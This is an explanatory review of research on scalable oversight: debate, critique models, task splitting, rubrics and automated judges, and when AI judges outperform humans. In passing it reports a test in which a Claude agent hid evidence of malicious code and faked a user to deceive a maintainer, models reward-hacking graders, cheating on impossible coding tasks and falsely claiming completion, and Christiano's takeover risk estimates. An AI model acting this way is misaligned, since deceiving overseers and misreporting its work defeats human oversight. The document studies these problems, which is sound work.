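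Developers can't count on users to report bad outcomes either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI had distorted people's beliefs or actions. In 0.048% of them, it found signs that a user had adopted a distorted view of reality, such as acting on a false understanding. The researchers consider their estimates a lower bound, partly because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

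### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF at OpenAI, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argue that RLHF is only a temporary fix, according to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) in Forbes Australia. They reason that it gives AI systems an incentive to get a high score instead of teaching them to help people, and that more complex systems are learning to game the grading. The article also reports a November 2026 speech in which Christiano warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

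Christiano's example came from a test by the UK AI Security Institute. A Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub and needed a human maintainer to approve it. The agent hid evidence of what it had done and created a fake user to persuade the maintainer that the code was reasonable. The test doesn't show that training on human ratings caused this deception.

The research on feedback supports the first part of the warning. Training can favor approval over correctness when the people or models scoring the work can't check it, and ordinary ratings may not show that this has happened. The studies don't test whether this could lead to a takeover. That also depends on how capable AI systems become, what goals they acquire and what access developers give them.

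In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published two days after Field's article, Christiano also put the risk of a takeover over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. According to Patel's summary, Christiano thinks that better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

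## Can AI help make human judgment reliable again?

AI help can make human judgments more accurate, but much of the gain comes from people adopting the AI's answer. They then score higher where the AI is right but correct fewer of its mistakes. In one large study, showing people evidence instead of a verdict avoided this problem, although the benefit disappeared as raters gained practice.

### The original case for scalable oversight

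Scalable oversight began as a response to the expense of human evaluation. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) considered how to train a system when people can evaluate only a small fraction of its decisions. The system might learn from that fraction together with many unevaluated decisions, or from rough hints about its decisions as a whole. These methods would be enough if people reliably judged the decisions they did evaluate.

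Three papers from 2018 offered methods for a harder case, in which people can't judge the work even when they do look:

- Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed iterated amplification. A person splits a hard problem into easier ones, AI helpers solve those, and a model learns from the combined solution. The improved model can then help with harder problems.
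- Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides which is right.
- Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed learning what users want from interaction with them, then training a model on the result. In the recursive version, models trained on easier tasks help people evaluate harder ones.

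There was little evidence at first. Christiano and colleagues experimented on algorithmic problems. Irving and colleagues reported only one experiment in their debate paper, using images of handwritten digits, and wrote that it would take significant research to find out whether debate works with human judges.

Human evaluation can be costly or difficult, and these problems call for different remedies. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2023 review, makes a similar distinction. It treats mistakes due to limited time or care as tractable, but calls it a fundamental problem that people can give poor feedback on hard examples even with perfect information and extra time.

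### When checking is easier than doing

The 2018 proposals share the premise that checking an answer with the right help can be much easier than producing it. Suppose two debaters disagree about the result of a 1,000-step calculation. They compare their results at step 500, then at the middle of whichever half contains their first disagreement, and so on. After ten rounds they have isolated a single step, which is all the judge has to check.

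Checking each part separately fails if the parts interact. For example, a story can mislead readers through the order of its events even if each event is true.

AI help is also less useful when the helper shares the blind spots of the model that wrote the answer. If a rater catches 30% of errors unaided and a helper independently catches 80%, together they catch 86%. If the helper resembles the model and catches only 20%, together they catch 44%. The rater may also check less carefully after hearing that the helper found nothing, which would make the real figure lower.

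Sometimes no short check exists. According to *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), the original debate scheme assumed that the honest debater could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. Starting from one step, 50 doublings give about a quadrillion. The paper's new protocols need only a polynomial number, which grows far more slowly. This helps with long computations, but not with questions like whether a company should enter a new market, where the judge still has to weigh considerations that no calculation settles.

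### Splitting the task

In the best-known early example of splitting a task, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a model to summarize a book in parts and then summarize the summaries. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an early success on a realistic task.

Suppose a model splits a 100,000-word book into 100 passages of 1,000 words and summarizes each in 100 words. It then combines the summaries ten at a time into new 100-word summaries until one is left, writing 111 summaries in all. A rater can check any of them against 1,000 words instead of reading the whole book.

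But a detail reaches the final summary only if all three rounds of summarizing keep it. If each round keeps 90% of the important details, the final summary contains only about 73% of them. Checking each summary against the 1,000 words it summarizes won't necessarily reveal the loss, because a clue in chapter two may look trivial until the last chapter.

Xu and colleagues tested splitting on a wider range of questions. GPT-5-mini divided each question into about nine subtasks and answered them. People supplied answers where the model's confidence was below 80%, which was about a fifth of the subtasks, and the model combined everything into a final answer. Compared with people working alone, accuracy changed as follows:

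| Questions | Effect of splitting |
|---|---|
| Long stories (QuALITY) | +25 points |
| Expert-level exam questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | +18 points |
| Facts that require a web search | +10 points |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | −42 points |
| Three tests of detecting deception | complete failure (0%) |

The samples were small because the team tested splitting only on the 191 questions where the model was least confident, about 15 of them from GPQA. Still, the failure on deception has a clear explanation. When people had to judge whether an AI in a conversation was behaving suspiciously, the model created subtasks about the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice. Nobody could answer the original question correctly because none of the subtasks covered it.

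### Criticism from another model

A critique model points out possible flaws, and the judge decides whether they are real. Saunders and colleagues developed this approach in 2022, and McAleese and colleagues followed in 2024 with CriticGPT. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. A critic that raises more objections also tends to invent more of them. The specialists in the DeepFact study did do better when they judged an AI agent's objections, though they also had more time with each claim.

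Critique may be more valuable during training than in a single judgment. In Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model on math problems using verdicts from a weaker model. They compared training with and without a critic:

- Without a critic, the judge saw only the problem and the solution.
- With a critic, the judge also saw an argument against the solution. If a share r of its eight votes accepted the solution, the solver earned r and the critic earned 1 − r. One model learned both roles.

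Without the critic, rewards kept rising while the solver's accuracy fell, because the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With the critic, the judge stayed about as reliable as before, and the solver kept most of its gains. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% for a model trained on the answer key, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. It was more useful that accuracy didn't collapse with further training, because a developer wouldn't know when to stop training on tasks without an answer key.

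The critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which also removed some useful detail. The experiment had no human judges, so it doesn't show whether people would resist persuasive critiques any better.

A judge may reject a flawed answer for the wrong reason. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) note in *FindTheFlaws* that most research on scalable oversight measures only whether the judge reaches the right verdict. They assembled solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, law, coding and Lojban, and experts marked many of the errors. In some coding examples, a faulty program comes with an argument that reaches the right verdict but misidentifies the fault. A judge who accepts such an argument would be marked correct in most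 experiments, even though a developer who relied on it would fix the wrong thing.

### Debate

Early experiments on debate had mixed results, summarized in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Short debates in 2022 didn't help people answer questions about long stories. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, and debate worked better than a single adviser. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges in the same situation, and that judges did better when the debaters were more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues found that year that judges who had the same information as the debaters didn't consistently do better with debate than when they answered directly.

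A debater can make up for information the judge is missing by quoting the decisive passage, but the quotation doesn't help much if the judge lacks the expertise to understand it.

Two newer studies tested debate on people with mistaken beliefs. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half of them skeptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, to judge factual claims about the disease. Carro and colleagues used ten scientific and technological developments unfamiliar to most people as topics, and about half their participants started with a false belief about the topic. In both studies, participants first gave an answer, then either followed a debate between two AI models or consulted one model that argued for a randomly assigned side.

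| Study and method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate looks clearly better, but as Recchia and colleagues warned about such comparisons, an adviser that is wrong half the time is easy to beat. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, people ended up right in 84% of sessions where the adviser argued for the truth and 37% where it didn't. If an adviser is right a share s of the time, and people respond to it in the same way, their accuracy will be

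0.84s + 0.37(1 − s).

This reaches the 70.1% achieved with debate when s is about 0.70. An adviser that was right 90% of the time would bring people's accuracy to 79%. Debate would then have to improve considerably to be worth the extra effort, although it might still catch more of the adviser's errors.

The result from Carro and colleagues has a different weakness. Participants in the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so more than half of their 16-point gain only brought them up to chance. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which would give the final score of 57.6% a margin of error of about ten points.

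Combining judgments helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and weighted each person's vote by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion after the debate added nothing. Debate helped AI judges less consistently. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that wasn't statistically significant.

Debate also assumes the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether presentation can cancel that advantage. In their debates about detective stories, one AI accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to add jargon, logical fallacies or length, or to exploit anchoring, the tendency to give undue weight to what one hears first.

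Among 369 participants, these techniques shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward whichever side used them. Accuracy was therefore about 17 points higher when the truthful side used them than when the mistaken side did. The sample was too small to show an effect for any single technique. The researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the average debate probably contains weaker manipulation. But training a debater to win would similarly select for techniques that sway judges.

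### People and AI as a team

A developer can give people only the cases where they are likely to improve the result, instead of helping them judge everything. The review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues supports this, since human-AI teams gained where people were stronger than the AI. Gains in those experiments were also more likely when the AI did part of a task instead of all of it.

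Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind split the judging of 1,918 sentences from AI answers between an AI and people. The AI searched the web and judged each sentence up to 50 times, and the researchers measured its confidence by the share of verdicts that matched. If that share was 62% or less, people decided.

| Who judged | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
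| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with people deciding the uncertain cases | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

Of the 1,918 cases, 280 were uncertain. The AI was right on 60.5% of these, while the majority vote of people was right on 71.3%. Handing these cases to people therefore raised overall accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points, even though people were worse judges than the AI overall.

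The team then tested nine kinds of help on the uncertain cases. Search results with selected quotations worked best, raising individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right without significantly changing it where the AI was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy further, to about 85%, when the AI was right, but significantly lowered it when the AI was wrong. Two opposing arguments from the AI, a minimal form of debate, neither helped nor hurt.

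The rise from 89.3% to 91.3% may overstate the value of the evidence. The people who saw the evidence came from the same pool as the earlier unassisted raters, and many had practiced in the meantime. In a later round, unassisted individuals reached 82.7%, up from 75.1%, and evidence no longer helped them. Showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made their judgments worse. A developer would therefore have to keep testing whether a form of help still works for the people using it.

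The gains were smaller when Xu and colleagues extended the idea to science, long texts, factual questions and deception. GPT-5-mini alone was right on 68.9% of 952 test questions, and the best combination of the model and people was right on 69.3%, about four more questions. The study was far too small to establish a difference that small. Three people voting together scored only 49.9%, but in 8.9% of cases they were right where the model was wrong. A perfect rule for choosing between the people and the model could therefore have reached about 78%. The model's confidence didn't identify those cases well, and on deception it was no better than chance.

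In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) looked for tasks where humans and AI could each contribute more. They had 416 people judge 3,957 questions from eight datasets, on subjects such as unsafe agent plans, deception, bias and factual claims. They chose tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%, so the results don't show how often current AI makes mistakes on ordinary work.

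In one form of help, people saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet with reasons, in random order and without confidence scores. The approximate figures in the table are derived from the published ones.

| Verdict of three people | Without help | With the AI's candidate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Accuracy where Sonnet was right | about 76% | about 84% |
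| Accuracy where Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Best possible result from choosing between people and Sonnet | 78.0% | about 72% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people corrected far fewer of the model's mistakes. Splitting tasks into parts with Gemini's help had a similar effect. Accuracy rose to 64.5% overall but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on questions that Gemini got wrong. On one dataset, the model had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, which left people mostly reviewing its answers.

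The pattern matches the over-reliance that Jain and colleagues found, but the comparison doesn't prove that deference caused the loss. Participants weren't in a controlled comparison of different forms of help, and the assistants lacked the web search that the AI models used when answering two of the datasets on their own. On one of those datasets, accuracy fell by 26 points when people saw the candidate answers.

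Unaided people were valuable partly because their mistakes differed from the AI's. The correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Gemini. Shi and colleagues still couldn't use this difference reliably. They tried 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and forms of help, and even when they chose the best rule after seeing the results, the average was 0.3 points below the better of the two sources alone. They suggest asking people for a judgment before showing them advice, or showing them evidence without a verdict.

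AI help can also distort evaluations of AI models. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 people labeled texts on subjective questions, some with suggestions from a language model. Those who saw suggestions weren't faster, but they felt more confident, and their labels shifted toward the model's. When researchers used these labels to grade a model, its scores were much higher, by as much as 0.56 for some labels on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores rose because the model had influenced the labels it was graded against, not because it had improved.

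### Tests and rubrics

A developer can avoid asking for an overall impression by replacing it with specific checks. A test might run a program or compare a final answer with a key. A rubric can give each requirement a weight wᵢ and record whether the output meets it (cᵢ = 1) or not (cᵢ = 0):

score = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

Narrow requirements make judgments more consistent, as they seem to have done for the students who assessed computer-using agents, but some errors remain. If a run must meet 18 requirements and a grader judges each correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, the grader gets all 18 right only 83% of the time.

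The larger problem is that anything missing from the rubric has a weight of zero. A rubric for a market report might award one point for each of ten topics. A report that covers all ten scores 100%, even if it includes a made-up competitor. Adding an item for invented facts would lower that report's score, but then somebody has to check the facts. Training a model on the score makes the rubric's omissions more harmful, because the model gets no reward for unlisted qualities and may sacrifice them for listed ones.

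A model can also reach the correct final answer without using the skill a problem is meant to test. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) describes science problems that are meant to test mathematical analysis but that a model can solve by bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval to close in on a number. Every step is correct, but the model has skipped the analysis. This may not matter to a user who only wants the number, but it would mislead a developer measuring the model's ability.

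People can't rely on another model to find such shortcuts. When three AI auditors examined the same 300 solutions, Claude and Gemini each flagged about 26% and GPT-5.2 flagged 46%. The auditors also tended to miss shortcuts on problems they couldn't solve themselves. When a checker looked for incorrect steps, only about 42% of the solutions it flagged contained a shortcut.

Using several AI graders doesn't necessarily help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 confident errors by a specialized grading model. In 82 of them, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer. Some of the reference labels may have been wrong, which would also explain the agreement. Either way, a vote among these models would hardly ever have revealed a problem.

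Reliable tests are still worth using where they exist. In the math experiment by Kenton and colleagues, training with the answer key produced the most accurate model, ahead of training with a critic. But people who design tests and rubrics have to decide in advance what matters, which is difficult for research whose value depends on something nobody expected.

### Errors in AI-written research

Research on AI safety could itself become work that people can't judge. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, considers a plan in which AI agents study how to make the next, more capable generation of AI safe. It argues that the agents could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments even if they never try to deceive anyone.

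Their central reason is that training on human approval removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the rest. To use invented numbers, suppose a body of research starts with 80 obvious errors, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and 20 subtle ones, which they catch 10% of the time. If each round of training removes exactly the errors reviewers catch, the counts change as follows.

| | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
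|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 80 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Subtle errors | 20 | 18 | 16.2 |
| Total | 100 | 26 | 17 |
| Share of remaining errors that reviewers would catch | 74% | 35% | 14% |

The research gets better, and reviewers find fewer and fewer errors in it. But they would now miss most of the errors that remain. In practice, training could also produce new subtle errors, so the total number might not fall.

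Bowkis and colleagues give more reasons to expect trouble. AI agents make mistakes that people wouldn't, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. They can also produce more work than people have time to review, and can eventually make arguments that people can't follow.

Agents that share training data may also make the same mistakes across many papers. If ten papers each had a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that a model is safe, and their errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about one in ten million. But if all ten relied on an assumption that had a 5% chance of being false, and they would all be wrong if it were false, that chance would be at least 5%.

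Splitting and debate don't fully solve this. A person may still have to judge whether an experiment on one model provides evidence about another, and then combine many uncertain results that depend on each other in unknown ways. Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting remains useful if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but whether this is true in safety research is an open question.

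The argument is strongest for work that lacks a clear standard of success. On questions with known answers, errors don't necessarily concentrate where the judge is weak. When Chandna and colleagues gave a reward model the story it had to judge, accuracy rose along with reward. In the DeepMind experiment, the critic kept a weaker judge reliable. Neither result shows what would happen with an open-ended research paper.

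Current models provide some evidence of the problem. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests from 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples. They add that many errors of this kind are still relatively easy to catch, but predict that this will change as the work gets harder to verify.

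Science often recovers from undetected errors because later experiments expose them. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that safety research can rely on this, since a mistake might not come to light until a dangerous system is released. They propose testing review methods beforehand. One team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another would try to find them with AI help. Unlike approval ratings, such a test would show which errors reviewers miss.

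## Where does human judgment stop being the better signal?

No study has directly located the point where human judgment stops being the better signal, and it differs from task to task. Models that grade outputs in place of people already beat unaided people on many short questions with known answers. On long professional work, one such model agreed with experts slightly less often than the experts agreed with each other. Agreement rates can't show whether the model or the experts are right when they disagree.

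A crossover is the point at which another signal becomes more accurate, for its cost, than unaided human judgment. The word can cover three different events:

- Unaided judgment becomes no better than chance.
- An automated judge becomes more accurate than a person at the same cost.
- Checking the work costs more than it saves, so redoing it is cheaper.

The point where models judge work better than people can differ from the point where checking the work takes longer than doing it. A lawyer may judge contracts better than any model and still find it quicker to write a new one than to check a model's draft.

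### When unaided judgment is no better than chance

Length alone doesn't reduce raters' accuracy to chance. In the claim-checking model, a rater who checked 20 claims in each of two reports picked the more accurate report 61% of the time. If the rater samples claims at random, checking 20 per report would give the same figure for reports ten times as long. Raters fall to chance when they can't recognize errors at all, and below chance when a cue such as length favors the worse report.

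People who lack expertise perform close to chance even on short questions. In the study by Recchia and colleagues, participants answered 55% of two-option questions about law, medicine and Lojban correctly before they consulted a model. Training a model with RLHF can make people's judgments of its answers even less accurate. In the study by Wen and colleagues, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of answers after one version of RLHF.

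Raters can also agree with one another and still judge short texts unreliably. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, reanalyzed SummEval, a dataset in which three experts and five crowdworkers rated 1,600 short news summaries from 16 systems. Differences between the systems explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings, depending on which quality they were rating, but only about 1% of the variation in the crowdworkers' ratings, no more than chance would produce. The crowdworkers' ratings were therefore useless for ranking the systems, yet one crowdworker's scores had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four. The experts weren't necessarily right, and they had seen each other's first scores before giving their final ones.

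### A worked example with an automated judge

Suppose that 2% of the claims in a text are wrong. A person has time to check at most 20 claims and catches 80% of the errors among them. An automated judge checks every claim but catches only 40% of the errors. For a text with n claims,

P(the person finds an error) = 1 − 0.984^min(n, 20)

P(the judge finds an error) = 1 − 0.992^n.

| Claims in the text | Texts in which the person finds an error | Texts in which the judge finds an error |
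|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15% | 8% |
| 20 | 28% | 15% |
| 40 | 28% | 27% |
| 100 | 28% | 55% |
| 200 | 28% | 80% |

The person is twice as good at spotting an error but runs out of time at 20 claims, so the judge overtakes just above 40. When errors are rare, a simple approximation gives the same answer:

crossover ≈ claims the person can check × (person's catch rate / judge's catch rate) = 20 × 0.8 / 0.4 = 40.

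The error rate cancels out of this formula, so the crossover doesn't change much for more accurate texts. To match the judge on a 200-claim text, the person would have to check about 100 claims. That would take over an hour at the 41 seconds per clause that annotators needed in *LongEval*.

The next table changes one assumption at a time. Each side's score is the share of flawed texts it rejects minus the share of error-free texts it rejects, so false alarms lower the score. Each side rejects a text if it flags even one claim, and the person raises no false alarms.

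| Assumption changed | Judge overtakes the person at |
|---|---|
| None | 40 claims |
| The person has time for 60 claims | 120 claims |
| The person has time for every claim | never |
| The judge catches 60% of errors | 27 claims |
| Half the errors that the judge would have caught fall in its blind spots | 80 claims |
| The judge wrongly flags 0.1% of correct claims | 42 claims |
| The judge wrongly flags 1% of correct claims | never |

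Even a low false-alarm rate has a large effect on long texts. At 200 claims, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of correct claims rejects 97% of flawed texts but also 87% of error-free ones. Even with the same false-alarm rate, the person would stay ahead at every length, because they check fewer claims and so raise fewer false alarms.

This matters less if somebody checks the flags. The same judge would flag three or four claims in a 200-claim text, and a little under half of those would be real errors. A person who checked only the flagged claims would find an average of 1.3 errors per text, compared with 0.3 if they checked 20 claims chosen at random. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) supports this use of automated judges. On 500 translated passages, a panel of models flagged 97.4% of the errors the author had labeled, though only 64.5%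 of its flags were correct.

Errors are harder to catch when the judge model shares a blind spot with the model that wrote the text, because the judge doesn't flag them for a person to check. Training a model to satisfy the judge would leave mostly these errors, so the point where the judge becomes more reliable than human reviewers, if measured before training, may not hold afterward.

The 40% catch rate is invented, and some real judges do much worse. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two open models found 12.1% of 145 verified errors in scientific manuscripts, and 22.2% when the prompt told them to verify the content. Those catch rates would move the crossover to about 130 and 72 claims, respectively.

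A judge's catch rate may also fall as texts get longer. *Development of Automated Software Design Document Review Methods Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o on documents of up to 7,000 characters. The models detected fewer inconsistencies in longer documents, with a sharp drop beyond 5,000 characters. Current models handle much longer texts. In the example, the judge would stay ahead on 200-claim texts as long as it caught more than 8% of the errors.

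### Professional work and exam answers

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison of model and human work on long professional tasks. It covers tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a financial spreadsheet or a legal document. Professionals in the same occupation compared deliverables without being told whether a model or a person had produced each one. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

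Across 220 tasks, the professionals agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. These figures give half credit when one side declares a tie and the other picks a winner. The five-point gap is small, but it averages over outputs of very different quality. Agreement was highest for weaker models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's. The grader, which used GPT-5, matched people less well on outputs from OpenAI's stronger models, possibly because models tend to rate their own outputs higher. It also couldn't reliably grade 12 of the tasks, some because they required internet access.

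The human verdicts were not very stable either. When other experts reviewed GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a professional's, they judged GPT-5's work better in 23% of their ratings.

People had a much clearer advantage in *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 224 real answers by high school students to 14 math problems. An expert graded each answer with a step-by-step scoring guide. A second person then graded 50 of the answers. The two scores matched exactly 82% of the time and never differed by two points or more.

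| Automated judge | Same score as the expert, student answers | Off by two points or more, student answers | Same score as the expert, model-written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% | 51.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% | 37.4% |

Models solve high school math almost perfectly, but being able to solve a problem is evidently not enough to grade someone else's attempt. In the 64 cases where Gemini's score was at least two points off, the most common cause was disagreement about how serious an error was. Gemini often gave partial credit where the scoring guide allowed none.

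The last column is more relevant to human feedback on AI because it covers answers written by models. The judges did better on these answers, whose errors Mao and colleagues found more uniform than students' errors. Gemini's 67.6% is still below 82%, but the second person graded only student answers, and people might also agree more on model-written ones.

### Agent runs and code

Automated judges of computer-using agents tend to accept failed runs that look like successes. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 runs of up to 100 steps. Three people labeled each run, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, matched the final label on 89.7% of runs. Across all judges, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one.

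The judges relied heavily on the agent's own account of its work. Removing the text of the agent's actions and reasoning changed 22.7% of verdicts, while varying which screenshots a judge received changed only 5% to 7%. An agent that wrongly announced success could therefore mislead even a judge that had screenshots of the failure.

On a harder set of 284 runs, the best judge's accuracy fell to 69.7%. Calling every run a failure would have been about as accurate, though the judge correctly identified roughly 70% of the successes and roughly 70% of the failures. The drop doesn't show that people were better, because the researchers mostly chose runs on which the human annotators had disagreed.

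The AI judge is much cheaper than human labelers. Judging all 1,019 runs with Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $100, or ten cents per run. The human labels took roughly 800 hours, or about 47 minutes per run across everyone involved. If a person earns $30 an hour, ten cents pays for 12 seconds of their time. At equal cost, the judge is therefore almost certainly a better signal than people on work of this kind.

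But a developer can't get much more accuracy by spending more on judges. A vote among the three best judges was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best judge alone, because the three tended to misjudge the same runs. Human review can therefore be worth paying for when a wrong verdict is expensive, even though it is less accurate than the best judge for the same money.

AI judges can be too strict as well as too lenient. In *AGENTHORIZON* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 was the best judge on the harder of two test sets. It rejected 90.0% of the runs that didn't fulfill the request but accepted only 71.8% of those that did, for an average accuracy of 80.9% across the two groups. Several weaker judges were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

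The researchers had people record themselves carrying out pairs of closely related instructions, then swapped the instructions to create mismatches. In one 115-step recording, the design contained a pentagon where the instruction asked for a triangle, but everything after that went as requested. The median recording had 121 steps, so a single wrong choice was easy to overlook.

Automated code reviewers also miss more in larger changes. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 1,000 code changes from open-source projects, each with a bug that developers later confirmed and fixed. The best reviewer, an agent using Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its top five comments in 71.9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, did so in 47.7%.

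In the study's statistical model, an increase of one standard deviation in the size of a change (on a logarithmic scale) multiplied the odds of detection by 0.59. A reviewer's chance of finding a bug would fall from 72% to about 60%, for example. Bugs visible in the changed lines were much easier to find than those that required knowledge of the rest of the project. On two large private codebases, where fewer bugs were visible in this way, detection rates fell by as much as 25.5 percentage points.

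This weakens the worked example's assumption that the judge's catch rate stays constant. But people also review large changes less effectively, according to earlier research that Yang and colleagues cite, so the drop doesn't show whether the human reviewer or the judge gains an advantage as changes grow.

### Different weaknesses

The crossover also depends on what the judge has to assess. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, an analysis from October 2026, compared the SummEval ratings with scores from 17 open models. They first predicted each score from the quality of the summary, the strictness of the rater and the quality being rated. In their model,

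log[P(score c + 1) / P(score c)] = summary quality − rater strictness − difficulty of the criterion − threshold for the next score.

They called a judgment hard if actual scores stayed unusually far from the prediction.

| Criterion | Hard for people | Hard for models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the source | 50.8% | 74.7% |
| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |

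Factual consistency was relatively harder for models to judge, and coherence was relatively harder for people. The researchers drew the line between easy and hard at each group's own median, so models could still judge consistency better than people do. "Hard" also means only that scores were erratic, not necessarily wrong.

The main analysis pooled ratings from experts and crowdworkers, which Narayanan found to be almost unrelated to each other. But the gap in consistency remained when Cong and colleagues compared only the experts with the larger models. Even those models had at most 14 billion parameters, and the summaries were short, so the result may not hold for stronger judges or long reports.

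In code review, Yang and colleagues found that human reviewers were better at catching problems that make code hard to maintain, while agents were better at catching severe bugs and reliability problems. So within one project, human judgment might still be the better signal of whether code will be difficult to change next year, but no longer of whether it will crash.

### Why agreement can't show that a judge is better

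Researchers usually validate an automated judge by measuring how often it agrees with people. This works while the judge is clearly worse than people, but it becomes misleading near the point where the judge becomes better than them.

If GDPval's experts made independent errors, their 71% agreement would mean that each was right about 82% of the time. A researcher who treated one expert's verdicts as correct would then score a perfect judge at about 82%, and a judge that copied the expert, mistakes included, at 100%.

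Under the same assumptions, GDPval's 66% agreement would mean the automated grader was correct about 75% of the time, somewhat less often than the experts. Shared errors or ties would make both estimates unreliable.

A judge can also appear to beat people when it doesn't. Many studies measure how often the judge matches the combined verdict of several people, then compare that rate with how often two individuals agree. If experts are right 82% of the time, a judge exactly as accurate as one of them would match the majority of three others 77% of the time, while two individual experts would agree 71% of the time. The judge's rate is higher only because the majority verdict contains less random error.

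This may partly explain why some models in *Judge's Verdict* (2025) agreed with the human consensus more than people typically agreed with each other. *Judge's Verdict* notes that such a result could mean either that the models were more reliable or that they oversimplified difficult judgments.

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, compared AI judges with human raters more fairly, using ratings of code summaries, messages describing code changes, and code readability. They held out one human rater at a time and compared both that person and the AI judge with the combined verdict of the remaining raters. On this measure, the best judges from the original studies scored below people overall. Newer models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 brought no consistent improvement.

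On items where raters disagreed, some judges still seemed to have an advantage. But on the code summaries, a held-out person showed the same advantage when put in the judge's place. Researchers had selected those items because particular raters disagreed on them, which makes those raters look unreliable and anyone else look good by comparison.

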